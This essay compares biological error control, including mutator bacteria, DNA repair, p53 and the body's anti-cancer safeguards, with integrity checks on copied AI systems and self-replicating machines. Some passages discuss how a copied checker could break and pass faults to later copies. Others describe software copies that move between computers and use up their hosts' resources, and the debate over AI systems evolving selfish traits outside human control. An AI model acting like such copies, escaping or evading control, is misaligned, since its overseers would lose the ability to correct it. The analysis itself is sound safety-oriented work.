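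As a population adapts to its surroundings, useful mutations become rarer and smaller in effect, and the 1% disadvantage starts to matter. Maddamsetti and Grant found that the rate of new point mutations later fell clearly in three of the six mutator populations. In one of them, *mutL* originally contained three repeats of a six-base sequence. By generation 2,250, a fourth repeat had appeared and disabled mismatch repair. By generation 42,250, the three-repeat version had taken over again, and the mutation rate was back at or near its original level. This kind of damage is unusually easy to reverse, because polymerases often slip on repeated sequences and add or drop a repeat.

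In another population, the first fault remained. A broken *mutT*, a gene whose protein destroys damaged building blocks before they enter DNA, had raised the point mutation rate about 150-fold. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss, 2012) reports that later changes in a second repair gene, *mutY*, lowered the rate by 40 to 60%. The LTEE suggests why the rate may fall in stages. Halving it removes half of the harm but still leaves a bacterium with 50 times the normal supply of useful mutations.

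Mutation rates fell faster in some other experiments. *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise* (2013) followed *E. coli* that had lost eight bases from *mutS*. Within 1,500 generations, variants appeared whose mutation rates were more than 35 times lower than the starting rate, although *mutS* was still broken. In the experiment by Tanneur and colleagues, the rate fell in all four lines that lacked both checks, in one case about 50-fold. Most of the lines whose rates fell had mutations in the added faulty genes. Those bacteria still had their normal genes, so disabling the faulty version could restore the check, which is much easier than repairing a broken gene.

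Selection restored accuracy in these bacteria because errors harmed their growth, but it did not protect abilities they were not using. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation* (2014) found that mutators did increasingly badly in environments other than the one they were evolving in. Hintze's language models lost their stored facts in much the same way when their answers did not affect selection.

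### How a digital copy compares

Unlike a cell, a digital copy can have a fixed record of the original. A checker with a developer's signed hash can compare the thousandth generation directly with the first, so errors cannot build up unnoticed. A cell can compare a new strand only with the one it came from. This is enough for cells partly because their genomes are short. *Bacillus subtilis* has about 4.2 million base pairs and gains a substitution roughly once in 700 copies. If the bits of a 70-billion-weight model went wrong as often as *B. subtilis* bases do, each copy would have about 370 errors.

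Hashing can also be very fast, as Kliukovkin found with large downloads, while proofreading takes energy and time at every correction. But if a system makes its own new reference value each time it copies itself, then, like a cell, it has no fixed record.

Cells are better at repair than AI systems that check their copies only with a hash. A cell can use the second DNA strand to correct a wrong base immediately, whereas a hash can only detect a change. Adding error-correcting codes lets software correct some errors too.

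Cells also rely on more than one comparison. A yeast cell that loses mismatch repair still has proofreading, which itself has some overlap. *Replicative DNA Polymerase δ but Not ε Proofreads Errors* (Flood, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) reports that one yeast polymerase can remove errors left by a faulty version of another, but not the reverse. In the package of five numbers, by contrast, one error in the checker ended all checking. A digital system could carry several checkers, but the overloaded repair in bacteria suggests that one check may work only because another has already removed most of the errors.

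The death of badly damaged cells is a further safeguard that digital copies largely lack. Yeast that lacks both proofreading and mismatch repair dies within a few divisions, so its broken checking genes are lost. A neural network can keep working with many slightly altered weights, so a copy with a broken checker may go on producing others. Selection would probably do little to restore that checker. Even a 100-fold rise in errors reduced the fitness of Lenski's bacteria by only about 1%, and ordinary file copying is so accurate that a system could lose its checker with almost no immediate harm.

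The most serious disadvantage of digital copies may be their uniformity. Lenski's populations came from one strain, but half of them never became mutators, and the rest became mutators through various faults in several genes. The yeast survivors likewise depended on rare differences among about a million cells in each test. Exact copies of a digital checker have no such differences, so they all share any design fault in the original. One benefit is that a single correction will work for every copy the owner can still reach and update.

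## How bodies stop cells that have lost their checks

When a bacterium loses part of its error control, its own descendants suffer, but an animal cell that loses a check can multiply faster than its neighbours while the rest of the body suffers, and the result may be cancer. A human body has some 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilised egg. Every cell with a nucleus has its own copy of the genes that control division. Copying errors make these cells slightly different, so natural selection also acts on cells inside the body.

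Suppose each dividing cell in a tissue leaves one dividing successor on average, which keeps the tissue the same size. A mutant with a slight advantage, leaving 1.01 on average, will have about 21,000 dividing descendants after 1,000 generations (19 years at one division a week) if its line does not die out by chance early on. Most cancers require several mutations, and any of these descendants can gain another.

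Aktipis and colleagues, in *Cancer across the tree of life*, describe cells that have lost their checks as cheating, because a body works only if it suppresses the reproductive success of individual cells. Selection among cells can also protect the body. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* points out that many potentially harmful mutations make a cell more likely to destroy itself, so its lineage shrinks at first.

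### Caretakers, gatekeepers and Knudson's two hits

In 1997 the cancer researchers Kenneth Kinzler and Bert Vogelstein divided the genes that protect against cancer into caretakers, which maintain DNA, as the mismatch repair genes do, and gatekeepers, which restrain division or cause cells to die. A cell that loses a gatekeeper immediately multiplies faster. Losing a caretaker gives a cell no such advantage, but its descendants gain mutations faster and are more likely to lose a gatekeeper, much as Lenski's mutators were more likely to gain useful mutations. Restoring a lost gatekeeper may stop a tumour from growing, but restoring a caretaker does not undo the mutations that have already occurred.

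Evidence that cells have a spare copy of such genes came from retinoblastoma, an eye cancer that affects about one young child in 20,000. About 40% of cases have a genetic basis (Cowell, 1991, *The genetics of retinoblastoma*). Children with the hereditary form usually have several tumours, often in both eyes, while other patients usually have one, which appears later. In 1971 the American geneticist Alfred Knudson proposed that every tumour needs two mutations, or "hits". Children with the hereditary form have one hit in every cell from conception, so any retinal cell needs only one more. In other children, both hits have to occur in the same cell.

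Knudson had data on only 48 patients, as *Theoretical Study of Retinoblastoma in the Hereditary and Non-hereditary Processes* notes, but two patterns supported his idea. He recalled them in a 1989 lecture, *The ninth Gordon Hamilton-Fairley memorial lecture. Hereditary cancers*:

- The number of tumours per carrier fitted a random distribution with a mean of three, as expected if each tumour needs one rare event. Such a distribution leaves e^(−3), or about 5%, of carriers without a tumour. Cowell puts the real share at about 10%.
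- Among patients with tumours in both eyes, the share not yet diagnosed fell by a constant proportion per unit of time, roughly as e^(−*kt*), where *t* is age and *k* is a constant. A single event with a steady probability would produce this pattern. Among patients with tumours in one eye, the share fell slowly at first and then faster, as expected if two events are necessary.

A calculation shows how much the spare copy helps. Suppose a child has 10 million retinal cells that could become cancerous, and each gene copy has a 3 in 10 million chance of a hit. A carrier will have three tumours on average. Among children with two sound copies, the expected rate is 10 million × (3 in 10 million)², or about one tumour per million children. The real figure for non-hereditary cases is closer to one in 33,000. One reason is that the first hit can occur early in development, so that many retinal cells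 inherit it and any of them can suffer the second.

Knudson later proposed that the two hits disable both copies of one gene, and researchers identified that gene, *RB1*, in 1986. In *Second hit impels oncogenesis of retinoblastoma*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) provided direct evidence by showing that a second hit drove tumour growth in retinal tissue grown from patients' stem cells. There may be exceptions. *Analysis of pathogenic variants in retinoblastoma* tested an *RB1* mutation in cells that also had a normal copy, and the cells behaved as if the normal copy were absent.

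### Human tumours without proofreading or mismatch repair

About one person in 300 has Lynch syndrome, which is caused by inheriting one faulty copy of a mismatch repair gene, usually *MLH1*, *MSH2*, *MSH6* or *PMS2*. Each of their cells repairs DNA normally until it loses its working copy. Their lifetime risk of bowel cancer is about 10% to 50%, depending on the gene, compared with about 4% in the general population. Women with the syndrome also have a high risk of endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb.

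Other tumours have a fault in the proofreading region of *POLE*, the gene for one of the main human DNA polymerases. One faulty copy is usually enough, because the normal polymerase does not correct most of the errors that the faulty one makes. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American sequencing project, compared endometrial tumours in 2013:

| Type of endometrial tumour | Typical mutations per million bases |
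|---|---|
| Most tumours with both checks | 2 to 3 |
| Tumours without working mismatch repair | 18 |
| Tumours with faulty *POLE* proofreading | 232 |

Yeast cells that lack both checks die after a few divisions, but some human tumours survive without them. In 2015 a team led from Toronto studied brain tumours in children who had inherited two faulty copies of a mismatch repair gene. The tumours with the most mutations had also acquired polymerase faults early. They gained about 600 mutations per cell division and reached about 20,000 in the protein-coding part of the genome within six months, but did not exceed that number. The researchers concluded that a cancer cell can survive only a limited number of mutations. Human cells have two copies of most genes, which probably makes their limit higher than that of yeast cells with only one.

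Patients whose endometrial tumours have the *POLE* fault tend to do unusually well, probably because the tumours' many mutations produce abnormal proteins that help the immune system recognise them. The fault that lets a tumour change quickly can therefore also expose it to the immune system, a check outside the cell.

### What p53 does about damage

The gene *TP53* encodes p53, a protein that controls a cell's response to damaged DNA. Healthy cells make p53 constantly, but another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction, so little accumulates. When DNA breaks, sensor proteins called ATM and ATR alter p53 so that MDM2 no longer binds it well. The level of p53 rises, and it switches on genes that can have several effects:

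- **Pause and repair.** The cell stops before copying its DNA or dividing, which gives repair enzymes time to work. If they succeed, p53 falls and the cell resumes dividing.
- **Permanent arrest.** The cell stays alive but never divides again, a state called senescence.
- **Cell death.** The cell dismantles itself in an orderly way, a process called apoptosis, and other cells consume the remains.

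What happens to a damaged cell depends on its type, the amount of damage and how long the damage lasts. Like rejecting a damaged package, permanent arrest or death stops the error from passing to daughter cells without the cell having to repair its DNA or even find the error.

About half of human cancers have a mutation in *TP53*. In many of them, the mutation does more harm than losing a copy of the gene would, because the p53 protein works in groups of four and one faulty member can disable a group. If half of a cell's p53 is faulty, only (1/2)⁴, or one group in 16, has four sound members. With von Neumann's voters, by contrast, two sound inputs can outvote a faulty one.

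Too much p53 activity is also harmful. In 2002 researchers described mice whose p53 was permanently overactive. These mice developed few tumours but aged early and died young. Mice with extra copies of the p53 gene under normal control resisted cancer without ageing early. A strict check therefore does less harm if it acts only when there is damage.

### Peto's paradox and the elephant's extra copies

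If every cell had the same chance of starting a cancer, large animals would hardly survive. An elephant has roughly 60 times as many cells as a person. If a person had a 20% lifetime risk of cancer, an elephant with equally risky cells would have a 0.8⁶⁰ chance of avoiding it, or about one in 650,000. Elephants live for decades, so their cells must be better protected. This puzzle is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Lynch (2025) points out in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that larger bodies do get more cancer within a species, as taller people get more than shorter ones.

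*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) rejected the paradox after finding more cancer in larger species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) replied that Peto had predicted that risk should rise with the number of cells, not that there should be no relationship. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) likewise argues that a small increase does not remove the puzzle, because the predicted increase is enormous.

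Both sides can be right, because many biologists had defined the paradox as a complete lack of correlation, and Butler and colleagues tested that claim. They also found that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as their body size changed, so they too think large animals have extra protection. The size of the remaining increase is less certain because statistical choices can influence the answer, as *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* shows using this dispute.

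Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, while humans have one per set of chromosomes. The extra copies are retrogenes, which arise when a cell copies a gene's RNA back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere in the genome. *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* recounts that in 2015 Abegglen and colleagues counted the copies and found that radiation killed elephant white blood cells more readily than human ones. In 2016 Sulak and colleagues reported in *TP53 copy number expansion* that several retrogenes are active and make elephant cells more sensitive to DNA damage, though the retrogenes do not seem to switch on other genes as p53 does. *P53 at the start of the 21st century* describes one proposed explanation, that a retrogene's protein pairs with ordinary p53 and shields it from MDM2, leaving a reserve of p53 that can act quickly.

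Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, doubts that the TP53 retrogenes spread because they prevent cancer. The original retrogene had already shrunk from 390 amino acids to 157 before it multiplied, and 14 of the 19 retrogenes now encode 88 or fewer. Nunney found no convincing sign of selection and concluded that chance could explain how they accumulated.

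A gene that spread by chance can still be useful. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* found that one shortened protein can trigger cell death without switching on any genes. The same paper cites a survey that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but a true rate of up to about 8% could produce that result in so small a group. Asian elephants also have about 20 copies of TP53, yet they appear to develop more tumours than savanna elephants, according to the review *Aging*. There is good evidence that elephant cells die readily when damaged, but how much the retrogenes help prevent cancer remains uncertain.

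### Safeguards that do not rely on detecting the cell's own damage

A cell that has lost p53 still faces other limits. Salzet (2026), in *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution*, describes tissue structure, immune surveillance and tumour-suppressing genes as enforcement devices. Tumours have to get past several of them.

| Safeguard | What it does | How tumours commonly escape |
|---|---|---|
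| Limit on divisions | stops a lineage when its chromosome ends become too short | cells make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends |
| Tissue structure | confines long-term division to a few stem cells | mutations keep other cells dividing and in place |
| Signals from neighbours | allow division only when and where the tissue needs it | growth signals stay on, or cells stop responding to crowding |
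| Immune surveillance | kills cells that display abnormal proteins | cells stop displaying the proteins or suppress the attack |

Chromosomes end in repeated sequences called telomeres, which shorten at each division unless the cell makes telomerase. Human cells grown in a dish typically stop dividing after 40 to 60 divisions. A tumour needs several mutations in succession, and 20 doublings turn one cell into about a million. If each new mutation requires another million cells to make it likely, five mutations take 100 divisions. The limit therefore works against a lineage that keeps gaining mutations, even though it depends on the lineage's age rather than on damage.

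The telomere limit on cell division depends partly on the cell's other checks. Short telomeres stop division partly through p53, and cells without p53 can keep dividing until their chromosomes fuse and break. Most of these cells then die. In the rare survivors, telomerase is usually active, as it is in roughly 85 to 90% of cancers.

Tissue structure removes many mutant cells without detecting them. In the gut, stem cells at the bottom of small pits produce cells that move upwards, specialise and fall off within about five days. A mutation in one of these short-lived cells usually disappears with it. Most bowel tumours begin when cells lose both copies of *APC*, a gatekeeper gene, and then keep dividing instead of specialising and falling off. Skin also replaces itself constantly, in about 40 to 56 days according to *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*.

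Normal cells also need growth signals from the cells around them, and most stop dividing when crowded. Many die if they come loose from their surroundings. A common mutation in the gene *KRAS* keeps an internal growth switch on even when no signal arrives. Losing the proteins that hold neighbouring cells together can weaken the response to crowding and help tumour cells spread.

The immune system inspects cells from outside. Each cell displays fragments of its proteins on its surface, held by molecules called MHC, and T cells can kill a cell that displays an abnormal fragment. A tumour cell can evade T cells by losing its MHC, but natural killer cells attack cells with too little MHC. A missing display can therefore count as a failure, like a missing attestation report. Many tumours survive by producing proteins that switch off nearby T cells, and some cancer drugs block those proteins. People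 who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant get cancer about two to three times as often as others. This supports the idea of immune surveillance, though part of the excess is caused by viruses that the weakened immune system fails to control.

### Computer systems modelled on immunity and cancer

Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, took the principle of "no secure layer" from immunology. Disease can attack any cell, including protective white blood cells, but other white blood cells can then act against the damaged ones. They argued that mutual protection can replace a secure set of programs, and proposed small monitoring programs that would check other programs and one another, and could suspend, restart or stop any that behaved abnormally.

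Their proposal also addresses the problem of exact copies all missing the same threat. White blood cells avoid this by assembling their receptors partly at random, and the proposed monitors would have random detectors and short lives too. The body eliminates most white blood cells that react to its own proteins so that they do not attack healthy cells, and the computer version would need a similar filter. Somayaji and colleagues left the filter and a full implementation to later work. They think the analogy's most important limitation is probably confidentiality, because the immune system promotes survival and does not need to protect secrets.

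*A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death* (Olsen and Siegelmann, 2007) describes a simulation of something closer to cancer. Agents copied themselves on a three-dimensional grid until there were about 4,000. Every agent had the same four protocols, which controlled copying, suppressed copying after damage, repaired faults and shut down an agent beyond repair. If all four failed in a certain order, the agent became "irregular" and copied itself without limit, and its offspring inherited the faults. Irregular agents could fill the grid with 32,000 copies.

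Healthy agents responded to crowding by sending a "Please Die" signal. This signal alone failed, leaving fewer than 400 healthy agents among about 30,000 irregular ones. Olsen and Siegelmann then had each dying agent send an "I Died" signal to its neighbours. Irregular agents grew in tight clusters, so one death could set off others, while healthy agents were mostly too far apart to receive many signals.

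| When an agent shut down | Healthy agents after 1,000 steps | Irregular agents after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| After two signals of any kind | 2,996 | 89 |
| After ten signals of one kind | 18 | 720 |
| After two of one kind, with signalling delayed until 10,000 agents were irregular | 15 | 656 |

The best version kept irregular agents to 2.88% of the population but never eliminated them. It also assumed that irregular agents, which ignored every other rule, would still shut down when they received enough signals. That assumption is generous, because real tumours often lose the ability to respond to signals for cell death. The simulation supports early action by neighbours, but it does not show what would happen if copies could inherit a failure to respond.

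*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI safety could learn from how immune defences cooperate, limit attacks on healthy tissue and repair damage. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) likens cancer cells to parts of an AI system that pursue their own goals, and favours restoring communication with them over destroying them. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses the body's controls to argue that developers should set separate limits on how many copies a system makes and on what those copies can pass on.

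The body does not rely only on a damaged cell's own restraint, and this is the most useful part of the analogy for copied checkers. In the package of five numbers, nothing stopped a copy whose checker accepted everything. A cell whose own checks have failed may still run out of divisions, be shed from the tissue or be killed by a T cell. A program's neighbours or host could likewise check it. But all the body's cells inherit their DNA from one fertilised egg, so a fault in that egg's DNA can also affect the outside checks.

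### Why cells have a reason for restraint that copies may lack

Selection among animals has favoured genes that restrain cells, because animals that die of cancer before reproducing leave no offspring. Only egg and sperm cells pass genes to the next generation, so a skin cell's lineage ends when the body dies, however fast it has multiplied. Each new body also starts from a single cell and therefore does not inherit most of the mutations that its parents' other cells accumulated.

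A software copy can survive the loss of the machine or group it came from. If it can move to another computer, it may gain from using up the first one's resources. The nearest biological case is transmissible cancer. One such tumour began in a single dog thousands of years ago and still spreads between dogs during mating. Selection among copies that can leave their hosts would not by itself produce the restraint found in body cells.

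People could do that selecting instead. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry expects AI systems to evolve selfish traits only if they reproduce without human control. He compares present systems with domesticated animals, because developers and users keep the ones they find helpful. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can also go wrong, because they judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they also compare AI evolution with cancer, noting that tumours reuse developmental programs already in the genome and that AI could similarly reuse existing code without waiting for lucky mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they want humans to keep complete central control of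 AI reproduction.

Boudry is right that human choice can partly do for AI systems what selection among bodies does for cells. But people can select only for what they notice, and a copy with a broken checker may behave normally for many generations.

Restraint can sometimes evolve without a shared body. *Programed death is favored by natural selection in spatial systems* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2015) describes a model in which individuals place their offspring nearby and deplete local resources. Lineages whose members die on schedule do better in the long run because they leave more resources for their descendants. The result depends on offspring staying close, so it gives less reason to expect restraint from software that can copy itself to a distant computer.

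## Self-replicating machines and robot controllers

A self-copying program runs on a computer that people have already built, but a self-replicating machine must also build its copy's body, including any sensors used for checking. Errors can occur in the copy's instructions or its body, and a check on one can miss a fault in the other.

### A description used twice

John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, four years before his lectures on unreliable voters. A machine that carries a complete description of itself seems impossible at first, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using a single description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

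- a builder, which constructs any machine from its description
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which operates the other two in the right order
- a description of the builder, copier and controller, but not of itself

Von Neumann's self-replicating machine sits in a store of loose parts. Its builder follows a description to make a new builder, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. Scientific American compares this to a blueprint that includes a plan for a photocopier. Once the crew finishes the new building and its photocopier, it copies the blueprint and leaves the copy there. Cells also use DNA both as instructions to follow and as something to copy, which von Neumann worked out several years before molecular biologists did.

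The order of the steps affects what a check can find. The builder makes the child's body from the parent's description, so an error in the child's copy of that description does not affect the child's body. The error first appears in the grandchild's body, as *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* illustrates. A test of the child's behaviour would therefore miss the error, but a hash of the child's description would reveal it.

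Von Neumann noted that a random change to a self-replicating machine's description usually prevents further copying. He then considered a machine whose description includes an extra device that it builds but does not need for copying. If the description of that device changes, the machine's descendants still copy themselves, and they all build the altered device. An integrity checker is also unnecessary for copying, so damage to its description could pass to every descendant in the same way.

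If a parent's checker is broken but its description is intact, its child can still have a working checker, because each child's checker is built from the description. The fault then lasts only one generation, unless an error arises in the description and the broken checker misses it.

*From Idea to Reality* notes that von Neumann's design did not cover fuel or self-maintenance, so outside damage could easily disable the machine. Von Neumann worked out only one version in detail, on a grid of cells like the one Toom later used. The machine and its description took up about 200,000 cells, too many for the computers of the time, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995.

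### Errors in the built machine

A description can give the length of a part as a number, but the machine measures that length with its own gauge. Suppose the parent's gauge is 1% too long. A part that should be 100 millimetres long comes out at 101, and the gauge the parent makes for the child is also 1% too long. The child's description is correct in every bit, and its parts all seem to be the right length when it measures them.

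| Fault in the parent | Does a sound hash check of the description reveal it? | What the descendants inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the builder's description | yes | usually nothing, because copying stops |
| Error in the checker's description | yes | a faulty checker |
| Broken checker, intact description | no | a sound checker |
| Gauge 1% too long, intact description | no | a gauge 1% too long |

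Whether such errors build up depends on how much of a parent's inaccuracy passes to its child. In a simple model,

child's error = *a* × parent's error + new error

Suppose each generation adds a new error of 1%, always in the same direction. If *a* is 0.5, the total error settles at 2%. If *a* is 1, as with the gauge, it reaches 10% after ten generations and keeps rising. If *a* is 1.1, because crude tools make even cruder ones, it reaches 16% after ten generations and grows faster with each generation.

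Biologists found a similar threshold in ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins. Ribosomes are themselves partly made of protein, so an inaccurate ribosome can help produce even less accurate ones. Models from the 1970s showed that the error rate stabilizes if accuracy is above a critical level, and otherwise rises until the cell can no longer make proteins. Living cells normally stay above this threshold.

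### Kowald's argument about space probes

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, applies this idea to a puzzle about extraterrestrial life. Self-replicating probes could spread across the galaxy in a few million years, yet nobody has found one in the solar system. Kowald, a researcher on ageing, suggests that every line of probes breaks down before it gets far. His argument goes as follows:

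1. Machines can make parts only with limited accuracy.
2. A probe's tools make the next probe's tools. Below a critical accuracy, each generation is therefore worse than the last, until copying fails.
3. The builders have limited lifespans and resources, so they want results from nearby stars soon and have little use for a probe that can copy itself forever.
4. Higher accuracy means more checks, more rejected parts and more equipment, all of which slow copying down. The best design for the builders is therefore below the critical accuracy.
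5. Every line of probes eventually fails, and most of the galaxy never sees one.

Kowald illustrates the decline with a toy model in which each generation works 95% as well as the one before and copying stops when performance falls to 10%. In the model, stars are 5 light years apart and the first copy takes 500 years to build. The probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light years, a distance that perfect copies would reach in 45,000 years.

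Error-correcting codes can keep a probe's digital instructions far more accurate than its machine parts. Perfect instructions help because each probe is built to the original plan instead of being modelled on its parent's worn parts. But Kowald's second premise concerns the parts, and he states that the decline happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers. Perfect instructions cannot correct a gauge that is too long unless the probe has something accurate to compare it with.

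Kowald accepts that a probe could be accurate enough to copy itself indefinitely, so his conclusion depends on the third and fourth premises. He supports the fourth with a rough curve of copying time against accuracy, since nobody has data on such machines. The third has to hold for every civilisation, because a single civilisation that wanted lasting probes could fill the galaxy with them. The argument is therefore weak as an explanation for the whole galaxy, but it gives good reason to expect that some builders would accept a limited lineage. Kowald also points out that a probe has to build its own quality checkpoints, so these checkers are copied too and have the same limited accuracy as its other parts.

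The argument hardly applies to an AI system that copies itself between existing computers, because an error in one copy does not affect the factory that makes the next computer. It would apply if the system also ran the factory and made the factory's tools.

Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) suggests two other limits. Materials age during a journey of 10,000 years or more, and a probe may be unable to carry out every industrial process needed to turn raw rock into finished parts. Better checks on copying would not remove either limit.

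### A blueprint that scrambles itself

The Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology organisation, held a workshop in 1999 on rules for machines that build things molecule by molecule. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reproduce the resulting Foresight Guidelines, which they helped to draft. Under one guideline, any self-replicating device that carries enough information to describe its own manufacture should encrypt that information so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

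The five numbers from the earlier package, written as 31415, illustrate this. To encode them, a program multiplies 31,415 by 7 and keeps the last five digits, 19905. To decode them, it multiplies 19,905 by 57,143 and again keeps the last five digits, 31415. If a copying error changes the stored number to 19906, the decoded number is 88558, and every digit is wrong. With this simple formula, an error further to the left spoils fewer digits. A suitable cipher scrambles the whole blueprint wherever the error falls, but with some common ciphers a wrong bit affects only itself or a short block.

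This protection comes from the encoding, so no separate program has to return "accept" or "reject". A machine whose checker accepts everything still cannot build anything useful from a scrambled blueprint. If the decoder breaks, its output is probably nonsense too, and copying stops.

The encoding protects the blueprint only while it is encrypted. An error after decoding can still affect the child's body, and the encoding can't protect against a faulty gauge. The machine also has to carry the decoding key, and with many ciphers the same key can encrypt an altered blueprint. A variant that stored and copied the decoded blueprint would lose the protection, but it might spread faster because it would skip the decoding step.

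This method would ruin many usable copies of a model's weights. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, about two thirds of copies had at least one wrong bit. Most of those copies would still work if stored in the usual way, but the encoding would make all of them useless.

The guidelines also recommend termination dates, records of each replication and dependence on a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. In a later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most such controls. The guidelines concern molecular machines that nobody has built, so their use of encryption remains a proposal.

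### Instructions by broadcast

In the broadcast architecture, a self-replicating machine does not hold the full instructions for building itself. Jacobstein describes a version in which a transmitter sends encrypted instructions to machines that store none of their own. Freitas and Merkle consider this one of the main ways to make a design safe, because it practically rules out copying outside a controlled setting.

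A broken checker does less harm in this arrangement. Each generation receives its instructions from the original source, so errors cannot build up in a description passed from parent to child. If the operator finds a fault, they can stop all copying by ending the broadcast. An agent that calls a model on a company's server depends on the company in much the same way.

The machines still need to recognise a genuine broadcast, and the checker that does this is itself copied. If it came to accept any signal, someone else could send instructions to that machine and its descendants. A mistake at the source would reach every machine at once. Physical errors could also pass from parent to child, because a correct instruction to cut a part to 100 millimetres does not fix an inaccurate gauge. Like the encrypted blueprint, broadcast control of molecular replicators has been proposed but not built.

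### Ellery and Eiben's lunar machine

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben describe a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from local materials. They calculate that 13 generations could produce about two million machines. To keep such a population under control, they propose several layers of safeguards to prevent it from evolving.

| Safeguard | How it works | What could happen if it is damaged in one machine |
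|---|---|---|
| Nested error-correcting codes | one code protects data that another has already encoded | a faulty corrector passes on wrong instructions |
| Five copies of the instructions | the machine uses the majority version | a faulty voter picks a wrong version |
| Fixed neural weights | the controller cannot learn after manufacture | a wrong weight stays wrong |
| Limit on generations | a counter stops a lineage, as telomeres do in cells | a counter that stops counting removes the limit |
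| Scarce supplies | people withhold salt from Earth or metals from a central lunar mine | the limit still holds, because the supplies are outside the machine |

Ellery and Eiben write that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of one bit in a billion, but that one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵) would be desirable for a population of up to a million machines. If the description being copied had a billion bits, the routine rate would leave an average of one wrong bit in every copy, while the desirable rate would leave one in every million copies. Further layers of coding can lower the rate as far as the designers like, but they use more memory.

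They also suggest using voting to protect the generation limit. Suppose each of five counters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. At least three will fail together in about one machine in 100 million, so probably in none of the two million. But if the device that counts the votes fails in one machine in a million, about two machines will escape the limit, and either could start a line of descendants with no limit. As in von Neumann's calculations, the final vote-counting device limits how reliable the result can be.

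Keeping the weights fixed is difficult in practice because Ellery and Eiben want to build the controller's neural network as an analogue circuit, in which small differences between parts change the network's behaviour. Each controller would need its weights adjusted to its own parts, but a machine that can adjust its weights can also learn. They acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it. A correctly tuned controller would also fail a hash check, as a quantised model does.

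Ellery and Eiben do not expect their measures to work forever. They conclude that machines in a growing population will inevitably diverge. If the population outgrows its generation limit, copying errors will eventually appear, and the designers will have "slowed evolution rather than halted it". They also mention a possible design so brittle that every mutation stops it from working, which would have much the same effect as Foresight's encryption.

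Of the safeguards, the supply limits depend least on a working checker, because people operate them from outside. But they are specific to the Moon, and Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars. The central supply points would also become bottlenecks as the population grows.

The complete machine and its layers of safeguards were still plans when they wrote, and only a few parts existed. Their 3D-printed electric motors were nearly complete, but they had not yet printed a working vacuum tube, which they needed for the electronics. They had built a circuit of two artificial neurons that steered a small desktop robot around obstacles.

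### Robotic blocks that copied a string

Engineers have built simpler machines that copy a pattern by joining ready-made parts. Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT reported one in *Nature* in 2005. Its parts were small robotic blocks that floated on an air table and collided at random. According to Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots*, blocks that collide in the right orientation latch together, and an error-correction step then separates any that have joined incorrectly. Levine (2005) writes in *Machines making other machines* that this takes surprisingly few rules.

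*Growing Machines*, Griffith's doctoral thesis (2004), describes the experiments in detail. He put a string of five blocks, coloured green, green, yellow, yellow and green, on the table with loose blocks, making about 40 blocks in all. The loose blocks formed three copies of the string. If each block in a copy had an even chance of being the wrong colour, only one copy in 32 would be correct, and three correct copies in a row would occur about once in 33,000 attempts.

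The blocks identified one another by short radio-like signals between coils on their sides. These signals were unreliable, so Griffith added several checks. Each message had 12 bits: seven of data, four that never changed, and a parity bit, which fixes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A block also had to receive the same message twice in a row before acting on it. Noise would pass the checks on a single message about once in 32 times, and the next message would be identical once in 4,096 times, so noise would pass all the checks about once in 131,000 times. Griffith found this sufficient for experiments of that size.

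He also measured how much such rules slowed assembly in a related task, in which blocks joined into a flat crystal. Unpowered blocks latched onto whatever they hit, so they joined quickly, but their crystals had gaps and differed each time. Blocks that followed rules formed crystals without gaps, though much more slowly, and requiring the colours to match roughly doubled that time.

The string served as the description, while each block had its own program, which people had loaded before the experiment, so copying a string did not copy the checker. A block with a faulty program might add the wrong colour to a string, and working blocks would then copy that mistake accurately, but the faulty program would stay in that one block. Griffith also mentions a special "infectious" block that could pass a new program to others, and such a block could spread a fault in the program too.

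An earlier version needed no program. Freitas and Merkle describe units made of LEGO bricks and acrylic parts, shaped so that pink units could not join blue ones. Griffith used them to demonstrate copying a string of two units. Because the check was part of the units' shape, a changed bit could not disable it, but a worn or badly made part could.

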